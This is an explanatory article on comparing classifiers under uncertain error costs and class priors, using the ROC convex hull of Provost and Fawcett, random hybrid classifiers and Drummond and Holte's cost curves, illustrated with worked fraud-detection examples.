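# Cost curves and the ROC convex hull for comparing classifiers under uncertain costs and class priors

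## Classification errors, their costs and class frequencies

Cost curves and the ROC convex hull are two graphical methods for comparing classifiers, the rules or trained models that sort cases into two classes such as fraudulent and legitimate. The better of two classifiers often depends on how much each kind of mistake costs and how common each class is, and people who build classifiers rarely know either exactly. Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett met this problem while building fraud detectors for a telephone company. They presented the convex hull method in 1997 and gave its full statement in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (2001). In 2000 Chris Drummond and Robert Holte proposed cost curves, which plot expected cost against the conditions of use, in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost*. Their longer treatment, *Cost Curves* (2005), appeared in a journal in 2006. The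 two graphs hold largely the same information in different forms, and Provost and Fawcett described the cost curve graph as an "intriguing dual" of their own.

### Scores, thresholds and ROC space

A two-class classifier labels each case positive or negative. By convention the positive class is the one that calls for action, such as defrauded accounts or patients with the disease. Some classifiers output only a label. Many output a score that is higher the more likely the case is to be positive, and the user flags every case that scores above a chosen threshold. Each threshold in effect gives a different classifier, since a lower one catches more positives but also produces more false alarms.

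A confusion matrix is a count of the four possible outcomes on a set of cases whose true class is known. Here is one for an invented classifier, B, on 600 cases:

| | Flagged positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly negative | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The true positive rate, TP, is the share of positives that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false negative rate, FN, is the share of positives it misses, so FN = 1 − TP = 0.20. The false positive rate, FP, is the share of negatives it wrongly flags, here 100 out of 500, or 0.20. Each rate is calculated within one true class, so it does not depend on the mix of classes. With 5,000 negatives instead of 500, B would raise about 1,000 false alarms and its FP would still be 0.20. Other common measures do depend on the mix. For example, B's precision, the share of flagged cases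 that are truly positive, would drop from 44% to 7%.

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection. ROC space has FP on the horizontal axis and TP on the vertical, and a classifier with a fixed threshold is one point in it. Perfect classification is at the top left corner (0, 1), flagging nothing is at (0, 0), and flagging everything is at (1, 1). Random guessing falls on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because flagging 70% of cases at random will, on average, catch 70% of the positives and wrongly flag 70% of the negatives. A point above and to the left of another has fewer errors of both kinds, so it has a lower expected cost whatever the cost of each error. Lowering the threshold of a scoring classifier moves its point from (0, 0) to (1, 1), tracing the ROC curve. Points of equal expected cost lie on straight lines, called iso-performance lines,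 from which Provost and Fawcett derive the ROC convex hull.

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are positive. An ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases. *ROC Graphs* (Fawcett, 2003) gives ten cases that a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) ranked with every positive above every negative, although a threshold of 0.5 still misclassified two of them.

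The worked examples from here on use four invented classifiers, each with a fixed threshold. Their (FP, TP) points are A (0.05, 0.50), B (0.20, 0.80), C (0.50, 0.95) and D (0.10, 0.58). A flags few negatives but misses half the positives. C catches nearly all the positives but also flags half the negatives.

### Expected cost

To say which of these is best, one needs a price for each outcome. Write p(+) for the class prior, the proportion of positives in the population where the classifier will be used, and p(−) = 1 − p(+). In general all four cells of the confusion matrix can carry a cost, including the two correct ones: even a rightly flagged account takes up an analyst's time. The expected cost per case is then

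p(+)·TP·C(hit) + p(+)·FN·C(miss) + p(−)·FP·C(false alarm) + p(−)·TN·C(correct pass),

where TN = 1 − FP is the share of negatives that the classifier rightly leaves alone. Drummond and Holte replace TP by 1 − FN and TN by 1 − FP and collect terms, which gives

p(+)·C(hit) + p(−)·C(correct pass) + p(+)·FN·[C(miss) − C(hit)] + p(−)·FP·[C(false alarm) − C(correct pass)].

The first two terms contain neither FN nor FP. They are what a perfect classifier would cost, and no choice of classifier changes them, so they cannot affect a comparison. What remains depends on the two bracketed differences, the *extra* cost of getting a case wrong. If C(miss) and C(false alarm) now stand for those extra costs, the formula shrinks to

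expected cost = p(+)·FN·C(miss) + p(−)·FP·C(false alarm).

Both extra costs have to be above zero, which Elkan (2001) calls a condition of reasonableness in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan shows that if flagging a negative costs no more than leaving it alone, while missing a positive costs more than flagging it, the best policy is to flag everything.

The baseline that drops out is the same for every classifier but can differ between populations, and Elkan gives an example where this matters. A widely used set of German loan applications comes with a matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan objects that refusing a loan produces the same cash flow whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal ought to be equal. Suppose the bank gains 1 on a repaid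 loan and loses 5 on a default. With one customer for each combination of applicant and decision, it ends up 4 down. With four good customers who all get loans, it ends up 4 up. The gap is 8, but the matrix makes it 6. The matrix is therefore wrong as bookkeeping, but it does no harm when choosing between classifiers on one fixed pool of applicants, because it correctly makes lending to a defaulter 5 worse than refusing and refusing a good customer 1 worse than lending, and these are the extra costs that remain in the derivation.

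Priors and costs enter the formula only as the products p(+)·C(miss) and p(−)·C(false alarm). Doubling the cost of a miss therefore has the same effect on a ranking of classifiers as doubling the ratio of positives to negatives, so a single number, the skew, can represent both priors and costs. A particular combination of priors and costs is called an operating condition.

### Why accuracy misleads

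Most people still ask first for a classifier's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. One minus accuracy is the error rate, p(+)·FN + p(−)·FP. This equals the expected cost when both kinds of error cost 1 and the classes are as frequent as in the test data, but both assumptions tend to be false.

Provost and Fawcett consider a domain where negatives outnumber positives by 999 to 1. A rule that always predicts the negative class is 99.9% accurate but finds no positives. Suppose a detector instead catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 1% of the negatives. In 100,000 cases, it finds 90 of the 100 positives and raises 999 false alarms, so its accuracy is just under 99%. Despite its lower accuracy, the detector has the lower total cost if a miss costs more than about eleven times as much as a false alarm. Provost and Fawcett report that class ratios around 100 to 1 are common in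 fraud detection and that ratios above a million to one have occurred in other domains.

The two kinds of error also rarely have equal costs. Classifying a poisonous mushroom as edible is far worse than the reverse, and Provost and Fawcett find it hard to imagine a domain where the two errors matter equally.

Fawcett and Provost's earlier paper, *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (1997), compares the accuracy and dollar cost of detectors for "cloning", in which a thief programs a customer's identification numbers into another mobile phone. It puts a false alarm at about $5 of an analyst's time and undetected fraud at $0.40 per minute of stolen airtime. Each detector was tested on 5,000 account-days, where an account-day is one customer's calls on one day. Never raising an alarm was right on 80% of account-days and always raising one was right on 20%, yet their costs were close, at $18,111 and $20,000.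 Two real detectors, with thresholds set for lowest cost, each had an accuracy of 85%. One watched for jumps in total usage and cost $6,938, while the other watched for unusual evening calls and cost $7,940. The standard deviations over ten runs were $470 and $313, so the difference between these two is only suggestive, but the first comparison leaves little doubt that accuracy can be a poor guide to cost.

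### Which class prior, and whose costs

Drummond and Holte point out that p(+), the proportion of positive cases, can differ across at least three sets of cases: the data used to train a classifier, the data used to build its confusion matrix, and the cases it classifies in deployment. Expected cost depends on the proportion in deployment, which is usually unknown.

Public datasets are a poor guide to real class frequencies. Drummond and Holte cite two sets of credit applications, with approved applications as the positive class. In the Japanese set 44.5% are positive, and in the German set 70%. Banks in the two countries may really differ, but it is also plausible that neither figure reflects reality. The Splice dataset of DNA sequences is a clearer case, because half its examples are positive, while in actual DNA the ratio of positives to negatives is more like 1 to 20. Classifiers A and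 C have the same error rate on balanced data, 27.5%, but at 1 to 20, A's falls to about 7% and C's rises to about 48%.

Researchers sometimes deliberately use test data whose class frequencies differ from those in practice. Fawcett and Provost fixed their test data at 20% fraudulent account-days, a convenient mix for an experiment, so a classifier that never raises an alarm is 80% accurate on these data. Drummond and Holte had a similar worry about their own work on detecting oil spills from satellite images, because the mix of spills and non-spills in their experimental batches was unlikely to match the mix in practice.

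The rates FP and TP stay the same when the class frequencies change, provided that the kinds of cases within each class do not change. For example, if a disease becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it, a test's FP and TP still hold and only p(+) has to be updated.

Costs are harder to determine than priors, because one can at least count positives eventually. In the cloning work, the cost of a miss changed with the contracts between phone companies, and the cost of a false alarm changed with the staffing of the fraud department. Even the $5 figure was doubtful. Fawcett and Provost note that a detector that watches for heavy use will annoy the company's best customers when it is wrong, which may cost much more than an analyst's time. For oil spills, Drummond and Holte thought each user of the system should choose the trade-off between missed spills and false alarms, so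 there was no single cost ratio.

The level of fraud also changed dramatically from month to month. To measure the effect, Fawcett and Provost trained one detector on data with 80% legitimate account-days, left its threshold alone, and tested it on mixes from 75% to 99% legitimate. A second detector had its threshold reset for each mix. The second had consistently lower costs, and its advantage grew as the mix moved away from 80%. The simulation varied only the volume of fraud. Real thieves also change their methods, and adjusting a threshold can't correct for that. Fawcett and Provost concluded that the target costs and class mix in such domains often can't be determined precisely, and that people needed a way to compare classifiers without that information.

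### The same classifiers under two conditions

Provost and Fawcett illustrate their method with two operating conditions, which this section applies to the four invented classifiers. Both conditions have five negatives for every positive, so p(+) = 1/6 and p(−) = 5/6. A false alarm costs 1 in both. A miss costs the same as a false alarm in the first condition and 25 times as much in the second, as it might in fraud detection.

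With equal costs, the expected cost of B is (1/6)(0.20)(1) + (5/6)(0.20)(1) = 0.033 + 0.167 = 0.200. The expected cost of C is (1/6)(0.05)(1) + (5/6)(0.50)(1) = 0.008 + 0.417 = 0.425, more than twice that of B.

When a miss costs 25, only the first term changes. B's expected cost is now (1/6)(0.20)(25) + 0.167 = 0.833 + 0.167 = 1.000, and C's is (1/6)(0.05)(25) + 0.417 = 0.208 + 0.417 = 0.625. The change in miss cost alone reverses the preference from B to C. The next table adds the other two classifiers and the two trivial rules that give every case the same label.

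| | FP | TP | Cost, equal errors | Cost, miss = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 2.125 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.625 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.153 | 1.833 |
| Always negative | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 4.167 |
| Always positive | 1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

A has the lowest cost in the first condition and C in the second. B does worse than a trivial rule in both, but these two columns alone aren't reason enough to discard it. If a miss costs as much as five false alarms, B has the lowest cost of the six, at 0.333 against 0.458 for both A and C. B and C have equal costs when a miss costs as much as ten false alarms. A fraud manager who could say only that a miss costs as much as five to twenty false alarms would therefore have to keep both.

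## The ROC convex hull method of Provost and Fawcett

Showing that the fraud manager has to keep both B and C required calculating each classifier's cost at several cost ratios. The ROC convex hull method gives the answer for any range of conditions from one drawing, which shows only the classifiers' error rates. The slope of a line then represents the costs and class priors.

### Iso-performance lines

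Suppose that two classifiers, at the points (FP₁, TP₁) and (FP₂, TP₂), have the same expected cost. With 1 − TP in place of FN, this means

p(+)·(1 − TP₁)·C(miss) + p(−)·FP₁·C(false alarm) = p(+)·(1 − TP₂)·C(miss) + p(−)·FP₂·C(false alarm).

Collecting the TP terms on one side and the FP terms on the other gives

p(+)·C(miss)·(TP₂ − TP₁) = p(−)·C(false alarm)·(FP₂ − FP₁),

and therefore

(TP₂ − TP₁) / (FP₂ − FP₁) = p(−)·C(false alarm) / (p(+)·C(miss)).

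The left side is the slope of the line through the two points. The right side, denoted m, depends only on the operating condition. Under a given condition, all points of equal cost lie on a straight line of slope m, which Provost and Fawcett call an iso-performance line. With m = 5, switching to a classifier whose FP is 0.01 higher is worthwhile only if its TP is at least 0.05 higher.

Each condition has a family of parallel lines, one for each level of expected cost. Every classifier on the line TP = m·FP + k, which crosses the vertical axis at height k, has the expected cost p(+)·C(miss)·(1 − k). Higher lines therefore have lower expected cost. With five negatives per positive and equal error costs, m is 5. The line through A crosses the axis at 0.50 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which gives a cost of (1/6)(0.75) = 0.125. The line through B crosses at −0.20, which gives a cost of 0.200. Both costs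 match the direct calculation.

### Building the hull and reading it

The method has four steps:

1. Plot each classifier's FP and TP in ROC space. A classifier that outputs scores contributes a whole curve. To draw it, sort the test cases from highest score to lowest, go down the list counting positives and negatives, and mark a point whenever the score changes. Cases with tied scores have to go in together, because otherwise their order in the file would make the curve look better or worse than it is.
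2. Draw the convex hull of all the points, including the trivial classifiers at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The part that matters is the upper boundary, which is the shape a string would take if one pulled it tight over the points from one corner of the graph to the other.
3. Turn each operating condition of interest into a slope m.
4. Bring a line of slope m down from the top left until it touches the hull. The classifier at the touching point has the lowest expected cost.

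For the four invented classifiers, the hull runs from (0, 0) through A, B and C to (1, 1). The segment from (0, 0) to A has slope 0.50/0.05 = 10. From A to B the slope is 0.30/0.15 = 2, from B to C it is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5, and from C to (1, 1) it is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. Each corner is the cheapest choice for the slopes between those of its two neighbouring segments:

| Slope m | Cheapest classifier | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, with five negatives per positive |
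|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Always negative | Below 0.5 |
| 2 to 10 | A | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.5 to 2 | B | 2.5 to 10 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | C | 10 to 50 |
| Below 0.1 | Always positive | Above 50 |

We can see why by moving right along the hull from (0, 0). On the first segment, TP rises by 10 units for each unit of FP, so the segment is worth following whenever m is below 10. On the next, from A to B, TP rises by only 2 units, so continuing is worthwhile only if m is below 2. Because the hull is concave, each segment is less steep than the one before, so once a segment isn't worth following, no later one is either. With equal error costs, m is 5 and we stop at A. When a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, m is 0.2 and we continue to C.

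D, at (0.10, 0.58), is never optimal, even though no single classifier beats it on both kinds of error. A misses more positives, and B and C raise more false alarms. D has a lower expected cost than A only when m is below 1.6, and a lower expected cost than B only when m is above 2.2. No slope satisfies both conditions, so at every operating condition at least one of A and B has a lower expected cost than D. On the graph, the segment from A to B passes above D, at a height of 0.60.

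The same argument applies to any classifier below the hull. The hull point directly above it has the same FP and a higher TP, so its expected cost is lower under every condition. That point lies on a segment between two corners of the hull, and because expected cost is linear in FP and TP, its expected cost is a weighted average of those at the two corners. At least one corner therefore has an expected cost no higher than the point's, and so lower than the classifier's. Provost and Fawcett prove the result with iso-performance lines and conclude that a classifier can be optimal for some condition only if it lies on the hull.

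This also leaves far fewer models to keep track of. A project may train hundreds of models with different algorithms and settings, and it can discard any that fall below the hull. A new model that extends the hull joins it and may displace older ones. One can discard any other new model without looking at the existing ones again. For example, a model at (0.30, 0.84) falls just under the segment from B to C, which is at 0.85 there, whereas one at (0.30, 0.90) would become a corner and take over part of the range of both B and C. Provost and Fawcett suggest that one could also search directly for models that extend the hull. *Convex Hull-Based Multi-objective Genetic Programming for Maximizing ROC Performance* (2013) does this by evolving a group of classifiers together, so that the hull of the whole group comes as close as possible to the left and top edges of ROC space.

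### When conditions are known only as ranges

If the user knows the costs and priors only roughly, the slope can fall anywhere in a range, which corresponds to a part of the hull. Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negatives per positive, a false alarm that costs between $10 and $20, and a miss that costs between $200 and $250. The lowest slope combines the cheapest false alarm with the most expensive miss, 5 × 10/250 = 0.2. The highest is 5 × 20/200 = 0.5.

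In the running example, C is the best choice throughout this range, although B ties with it at the end. The manager therefore doesn't need better cost figures to choose. But if there might be anywhere from four to eight negatives per positive, the same dollar figures give slopes from 0.16 to 0.8, and B is the cheapest for slopes above 0.5. It would then make sense to estimate how common fraud is. The dollar figures would matter again only if that estimate came out at more than five negatives per positive.

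For their own set of classifiers, Provost and Fawcett contrast the first range with slopes from 0.5 to 3, where three models are each optimal for part of the range. Over those same slopes, the running example switches from B to A at a slope of 2. The manager who judged a miss to be as bad as five to twenty false alarms has slopes from 0.25 to 1, where C is optimal below 0.5 and B above it. The manager's shortlist is the same as before, but the exact point at which to switch is now known.

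### The hybrid classifier

A team that deploys only one model from the shortlist has to choose again if conditions change. To avoid this, Provost and Fawcett (1998), in *Robust Classification Systems for Imprecise Environments*, proposed a hybrid classifier that stores every model on the hull. It takes a case and a number x, and applies the model whose FP equals x. For a known operating condition, the user computes the slope m, finds the corner where a line of that slope touches the hull, and sets x to that corner's FP. If costs change, the user only has to update x.

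Provost and Fawcett call a system robust if, under any costs and priors, it does at least as well as the best classifier available, which may be far from the best possible one. The argument about corners shows that the hybrid is robust for expected cost. It also has the lowest error rate for any class mix, because error rate is expected cost with equal error costs.

Provost and Fawcett then extend the result beyond cost to any performance measure that never gets worse when TP rises or FP falls, such as accuracy, precision or the share of positives caught. For any classifier below the hull, some point on the hull has both a higher TP and a lower FP, so it scores at least as well. However, this point may lie partway along a segment, where there is no classifier.

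Randomly mixing two classifiers solves this. Suppose a bank can tolerate an FP of at most 0.125 and wants the highest TP within that limit, a rule known as the Neyman-Pearson criterion. B and C exceed the limit, while A qualifies with a TP of 0.50 and D with 0.58. If the bank flips a fair coin for each case and uses A's answer on heads and B's on tails, the expected FP is (0.05 + 0.20)/2 = 0.125 and the expected TP is (0.50 + 0.80)/2 = 0.65, higher than that of any single classifier within the limit. A weighted coin can reach any other point on the segment between A and B. Using B with probability (x − 0.05)/(0.20 − 0.05) gives an expected FP of x. With a probability of one third, the mix is at (0.10, 0.60), directly above D.

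Discarding D is safe when the aim is to minimise expected cost, because some corner of the hull always does at least as well. But with an FP limit of 0.10, D is the best single classifier of the four. A team that had discarded D and was unwilling to randomise between classifiers would have to use A, catching 50% of the positives instead of 58%.

Some people will be unwilling to use a hybrid that interpolates between two models, because it could give two identical patients different answers. Provost and Fawcett admit that such a hybrid is also harder to understand. Its rates are long-run averages, so on any one batch of cases its FP may exceed the limit, as an ordinary classifier's may.

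In *Realisable Classifiers*, a 1998 conference paper, Scott, Niranjan and Prager gave their own proof that mixing two classifiers reaches any point on the line between them in ROC space. They tested this on records of thyroid patients, with the diagnoses merged into two classes. They built two simple linear classifiers, each from a single feature, whose ROC curves crossed. They computed the hull of the two curves from 1,700 test cases, then applied the mixtures to 1,700 separate cases. The resulting curve agreed with the predicted hull, as it did in an experiment with satellite images and five sets of features. They judged the agreement by comparing plotted curves, so they checked that the method works in practice but did not measure how closely the results match the prediction. They were right to use separate cases, because a hull drawn through the best-looking points on a test set tends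 to be a little too high.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also uses mixing to prove that the best possible ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never falls below a straight line between two of its points. If it did, choosing randomly between the two thresholds would do better. Real curves do fall below such lines, because the test set is small or because the model ranks cases badly in some range of scores, and one can then take the hull of that single curve. According to *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm adjusts a model's scores to produce exactly this hull. It works through the cases in order of score, and wherever a higher-scoring group contains a smaller share of positives than the group below it, it merges the two and gives them a common score.

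Sometimes the operating condition is unknown even when the system is running. Provost and Fawcett point out that the hybrid still has only one parameter to adjust, x. Analysts can lower x if they get too many false alarms and raise it if they have too few cases to examine. Each value of x gives the best trade-off the stored models can provide, so trial and error is enough. Tuning a single model's threshold also involves one parameter, but a different model may be better under the current conditions.

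### Limits on staff and on precision

The binding limit is often staff time. If there are P positives and N negatives and analysts can review K cases, the classifier must satisfy TP·P + FP·N ≤ K. Suppose K is 145 in the population of 100 positives and 500 negatives. B flags 180 cases, which exceeds the limit, while D flags 108 and catches 58 positives. Using B with probability two thirds and A otherwise gives an FP of 0.15 and a TP of 0.70, so on average the mix flags 145 cases, of which 70 are true positives and 75 are false alarms.

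Provost and Fawcett prove that the hybrid is at least as good as any known classifier under a single constraint of the form a·TP + b·FP ≤ c, with a and b not negative. The FP limit is the special case with a = 0. The guarantee can fail under two linear constraints, because together they can allow a region of ROC space that contains some classifiers below the hull but no part of the hull itself. In the running example, requiring FP to be at least 0.095 and TP to be at most 0.585 would admit D and exclude every point of the hull. The guarantee fails only under constraints like these, which forbid a system from being too good, and nobody would want them.

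A minimum precision is a more realistic constraint, but the theorem for a single constraint doesn't cover it, because a higher TP helps to meet the limit. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) studies alarms for hospital patients whose condition may be getting worse. Staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore all alarms, so the hospital may want both a minimum precision and a maximum number of alarms. *Partial VOROS* shows that each limit is a straight line in ROC space. For a minimum precision α, a classifier must lie on or above the line through (0, 0) with slope α·p(−)/((1 − α)·p(+)).

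The hull is still sufficient when both limits apply together, provided that mixing classifiers is allowed. For any classifier below the hull that meets both limits, moving left to the hull at the same TP lowers FP. This raises precision and reduces the number of alarms, so the new point also meets both limits.

The gain can be large even when the aim is to minimise cost. Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea in which the median minimum precision requested was 28.5%. With five negatives per positive, C's precision is 27.5%, just below this limit. Suppose a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, so that C has the lowest cost, 0.625. Among the single classifiers that meet the limit, B has the lowest cost, 1.000. Using C for 89% of cases and B for the rest gives a precision of 28.6% at a cost of 0.666.

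These limits reintroduce the dependence on class sizes that ROC space had removed. The slope of the precision line depends on the class prior, so the same hospital rule excludes more classifiers where fewer patients deteriorate. When the limit is a fixed number of analysts, doubling the number of cases moves the line even if the class mix stays the same. Ratigan and colleagues therefore require the numbers of positives and negatives in advance. A hybrid needs them only once it is in use, because it stores the same models wherever the line falls.

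Using a model that ranks cases, so that staff can start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time, doesn't avoid the problem, because the best ranker can depend on how many cases they look at. Provost and Fawcett show this with two rankers and 100 cases, half of them positive. The first ranker puts 20 of the positives at the top and orders the other 80 cases at random. The second puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom and orders the rest at random. If staff look at 30 cases, the first ranker gives them 23.75 positives on average and the second 18.75. If they look at 70, the first gives 38.75 and the second 43.75. The first is better below 50 cases and the second above 50, and at 50 both give 31.25. The area under the ROC curve, a popular one-number summary, is 0.70 for both, so it doesn't show which to choose.

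In their example, suppose a fair coin decides whether to flag the first ranker's top 20 cases or the second ranker's top 80. On average this flags 50 cases and catches 35 positives, almost four more than either ranker alone catches at the crossing point. The mix always flags the 20 sure positives, never flags the 20 sure negatives, and flags the other 60 cases, about which neither ranker has any information, half the time. The gain comes from combining the two rankers' information, so here the hull also suggests training a model on both sources.

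### How often one classifier wins everywhere

The convex hull method would be unnecessary if one model were usually the best under every condition. Such a model would form the whole hull by itself, and Provost and Fawcett call it dominating. They looked for dominating models in two earlier sets of experiments.

The first set comes from *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (1997), in which Bradley investigated whether that area is a better measure of classifier performance than accuracy. He ran six learning algorithms (two neural networks, two decision tree methods and two statistical methods) on six medical datasets of 113 to 768 cases. He varied each classifier's threshold or error costs to get 7 to 15 points per curve. Provost and Fawcett inspected the published curves and found that no classifier dominated on any of the six datasets.

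The result is right in direction, but some of it is probably noise. The smallest dataset covers 113 heart surgery patients, about a quarter of whom bled excessively afterwards, so each curve there depends on fewer than 30 positive cases. Bradley's statistical test on the areas under the curves distinguished only one algorithm, the decision tree learner C4.5, from the rest. Curves that uncertain will cross somewhere even if the classifiers are equally good. Bradley did think the crossings mattered in practice. He remarked that one of two curves with similar areas may be preferable at a particular operating point, and that the best approach for a specific application is to fix the required rate for one kind of error and minimise the other.

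Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) report the second set of experiments in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*. They used ten datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that machine learning researchers use for comparisons. Each had at least 250 cases, and decision trees were less than 95% accurate on it. The algorithms were a decision tree learner, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours (which classifies a case by a vote of the most similar training cases) with several numbers of neighbours, and bagged trees, which are many trees trained on random resamples of the data and then combined. One model dominated on only one dataset, Vehicle, where it was the bagged trees, though a few others, such as Adult, were close.

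For some of these datasets Provost and Fawcett list which model is the cheapest at each slope. On Road, where the task was to recognise grass, naive Bayes is the best below a slope of 0.38 and bagged trees above it. If there were five negatives for each positive, naive Bayes would be the right choice once a miss cost more than about 13 false alarms. Satimage, a set of satellite images, has a longer list:

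| Slope m | Cheapest model on Satimage |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Naive Bayes |
| 0.05 to 0.22 | Bagged trees |
| 0.22 to 2.60 | 5 nearest neighbours |
| 2.60 to 3.11 | 3 nearest neighbours |
| 3.11 to 7.54 | 5 nearest neighbours |
| 7.54 to 31.14 | 3 nearest neighbours |
| Above 31.14 | Bagged trees |

The need for a hybrid here is probably smaller than seven ranges suggest. The alternation between three and five neighbours looks like chance crossings of two nearly identical curves, and using five neighbours everywhere from 0.22 to 31.14 might lose very little. The changes between different kinds of model at the two ends are more believable. Provost and Fawcett assume throughout that the estimates of FP and TP are very good, and in 2001 they regarded the best way to put confidence bands around ROC curves as an open question.

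Such a list also leaves out how much a wrong choice would cost. In the running example, D is off the hull and so never optimal, but at a slope of 1.9 it costs only about 5% more than B, the best choice there. At a slope of 0.2, it costs nearly three times as much as C. The ROC graph shows both gaps only as distances between parallel lines, which are hard to judge by eye. This difficulty led Drummond and Holte to plot cost directly.

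## Cost curves and their relation to ROC curves

A cost graph has the operating condition on its horizontal axis and the cost on its vertical axis. A classifier with a fixed threshold, which is a point in ROC space, becomes a straight line on this graph. The construction is easiest to follow when both kinds of error cost the same.

### Cost lines with equal error costs

If a miss and a false alarm both cost 1, the expected cost is the error rate, p(+)·FN + p(−)·FP. Since p(−) = 1 − p(+), this equals

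error rate = FP + (FN − FP)·p(+).

A classifier with a fixed threshold has a single false positive rate, FP, and a single false negative rate, FN, so its error rate changes linearly with the proportion of positives. The error rate is FP when there are no positives, because the only possible errors are false positives, and FN when there are only positives. The classifier's cost line is the straight line from FP on the left edge of the graph to FN on the right edge.

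A's line rises from 0.05 to 0.50 and C's falls from 0.50 to 0.05. They cross in the middle, where the classes are balanced and both classifiers have an error rate of 0.275. B has an error rate of 20% in each class, so its overall error rate is 20% for any class mix and its line is flat at 0.20.

### Unequal costs

When the two errors have different costs, Drummond and Holte divide the expected cost by the cost of getting every case wrong, which is p(+)·C(miss) + p(−)·C(false alarm). After this division, the number that multiplies FN is

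z = p(+)·C(miss) / (p(+)·C(miss) + p(−)·C(false alarm)),

and the number that multiplies FP is 1 − z. This z is the skew, which Drummond and Holte call probability cost, or PC(+). Dividing its top and bottom by C(miss) + C(false alarm) gives the equivalent form z = c·p(+) / (c·p(+) + (1 − c)·p(−)), where c is the cost proportion, the cost of a miss as a share of the two costs added together. The result of the division is

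normalised expected cost = z·FN + (1 − z)·FP = FP + (FN − FP)·z.

This is the formula for the error rate with z in place of p(+), so the lines stay where they were and only the axis labels change. If the costs are equal, z is p(+) and the normalised expected cost is the error rate.

Both conditions in the fraud example have five negatives per positive. The skew is 1/6 when the two errors cost the same and 25/(25 + 5) = 5/6 when a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm.

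| | Cost line | Cost at z = 1/6 | Cost at z = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 + 0.45z | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.50 − 0.45z | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.10 + 0.32z | 0.153 | 0.367 |
| Always negative | z | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Always positive | 1 − z | 0.833 | 0.167 |

At a skew of 1/6, these values match the costs calculated directly, because the worst possible cost is 1. At 5/6 the worst possible cost is 5, so C's 0.125 corresponds to the 0.625 found earlier. Heights at different skews are therefore fractions of different worst possible costs. For example, B's line is flat, but its cost per case, measured in false alarms, is 0.2 in the first condition and 1.0 in the second. At any one skew, the classifiers rank in the same order on both scales.

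### Points that become lines, and lines that become points

The skew contains the same information as the slope of an iso-performance line, m = p(−)·C(false alarm) / (p(+)·C(miss)). If we divide the top and bottom of the formula for z by p(+)·C(miss), the top becomes 1 and the bottom becomes 1 + m, so

z = 1/(1 + m).

A slope m becomes a skew z = 1/(1 + m), so a slope of 5 becomes 1/6 and a slope of 0.2 becomes 5/6. Solving for m gives m = (1 − z)/z, which Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2013) use in *ROC Curves in Cost Space*. As the slope rises from zero to infinity, the skew falls from 1 to 0, so the steepest slopes are at the left of the cost graph. Drummond and Holte say in *What ROC Curves Can't Do (and Cost Curves Can)* that they first arrived at cost curves by rescaling the slope in this way.

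Some cost graphs reverse the horizontal axis. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) use that axis for the weight on false alarms instead of misses, so misses matter most at the left.

The conversion also turns a whole line in ROC space into a single point in cost space. Take the line TP = S·FP + k. A classifier on it has FN = 1 − k − S·FP, so its normalised expected cost is

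z·(1 − k − S·FP) + (1 − z)·FP = z·(1 − k) + FP·[1 − z·(1 + S)].

At z = 1/(1 + S) the square bracket is zero and FP drops out. Every classifier on the ROC line then has the same cost, (1 − k)/(1 + S), so all their cost lines pass through one point. For example, the ROC line through A and B, TP = 2·FP + 0.40, corresponds to the point at skew 1/3 and cost 0.60/3 = 0.20, where the cost lines of A and B cross. The cost line of any random mix of A and B also passes through this point.

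Both conversions can be reversed. A cost line with intercept b and slope a corresponds to the classifier with FP = b and TP = 1 − (a + b). A point at skew z and cost y corresponds to the ROC line with slope 1/z − 1 and vertical intercept 1 − y/z. This correspondence is known as point-line duality.

### The lower envelope

A user who can choose among several classifiers should use the one with the lowest cost at each skew. The lowest line at each skew forms the lower envelope, which is the cost curve of the whole set. In the running example, the envelope follows the always-negative line from the left edge, then the lines for A, B and C, and finally the always-positive line. The corners of the ROC convex hull come in the same order from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

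| Hull segment | Slope | Skew where the two cost lines cross | Cost there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative to A | 10 | 1/11 | 0.091 |
| A to B | 2 | 1/3 | 0.200 |
| B to C | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.200 |
| C to always positive | 0.1 | 10/11 | 0.091 |

Each corner of the hull becomes a line segment of the envelope, and each line segment of the hull becomes a corner of the envelope. Software can use this correspondence to find the envelope. In their geometry lecture slides, *Delaunay-Triangulations*, Mchedlidze and Strash convert lines to points, compute the upper convex hull of the points, and convert its corners back into lines. This works for any set of lines, not only those that describe classifiers.

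D is below the hull, so its line never reaches the envelope. It comes closest at a skew of 1/3, where D's cost is 0.207 and the cost of both A and B is 0.200. The cost graph makes it easy to see that the gap is small near 1/3 and large at 5/6.

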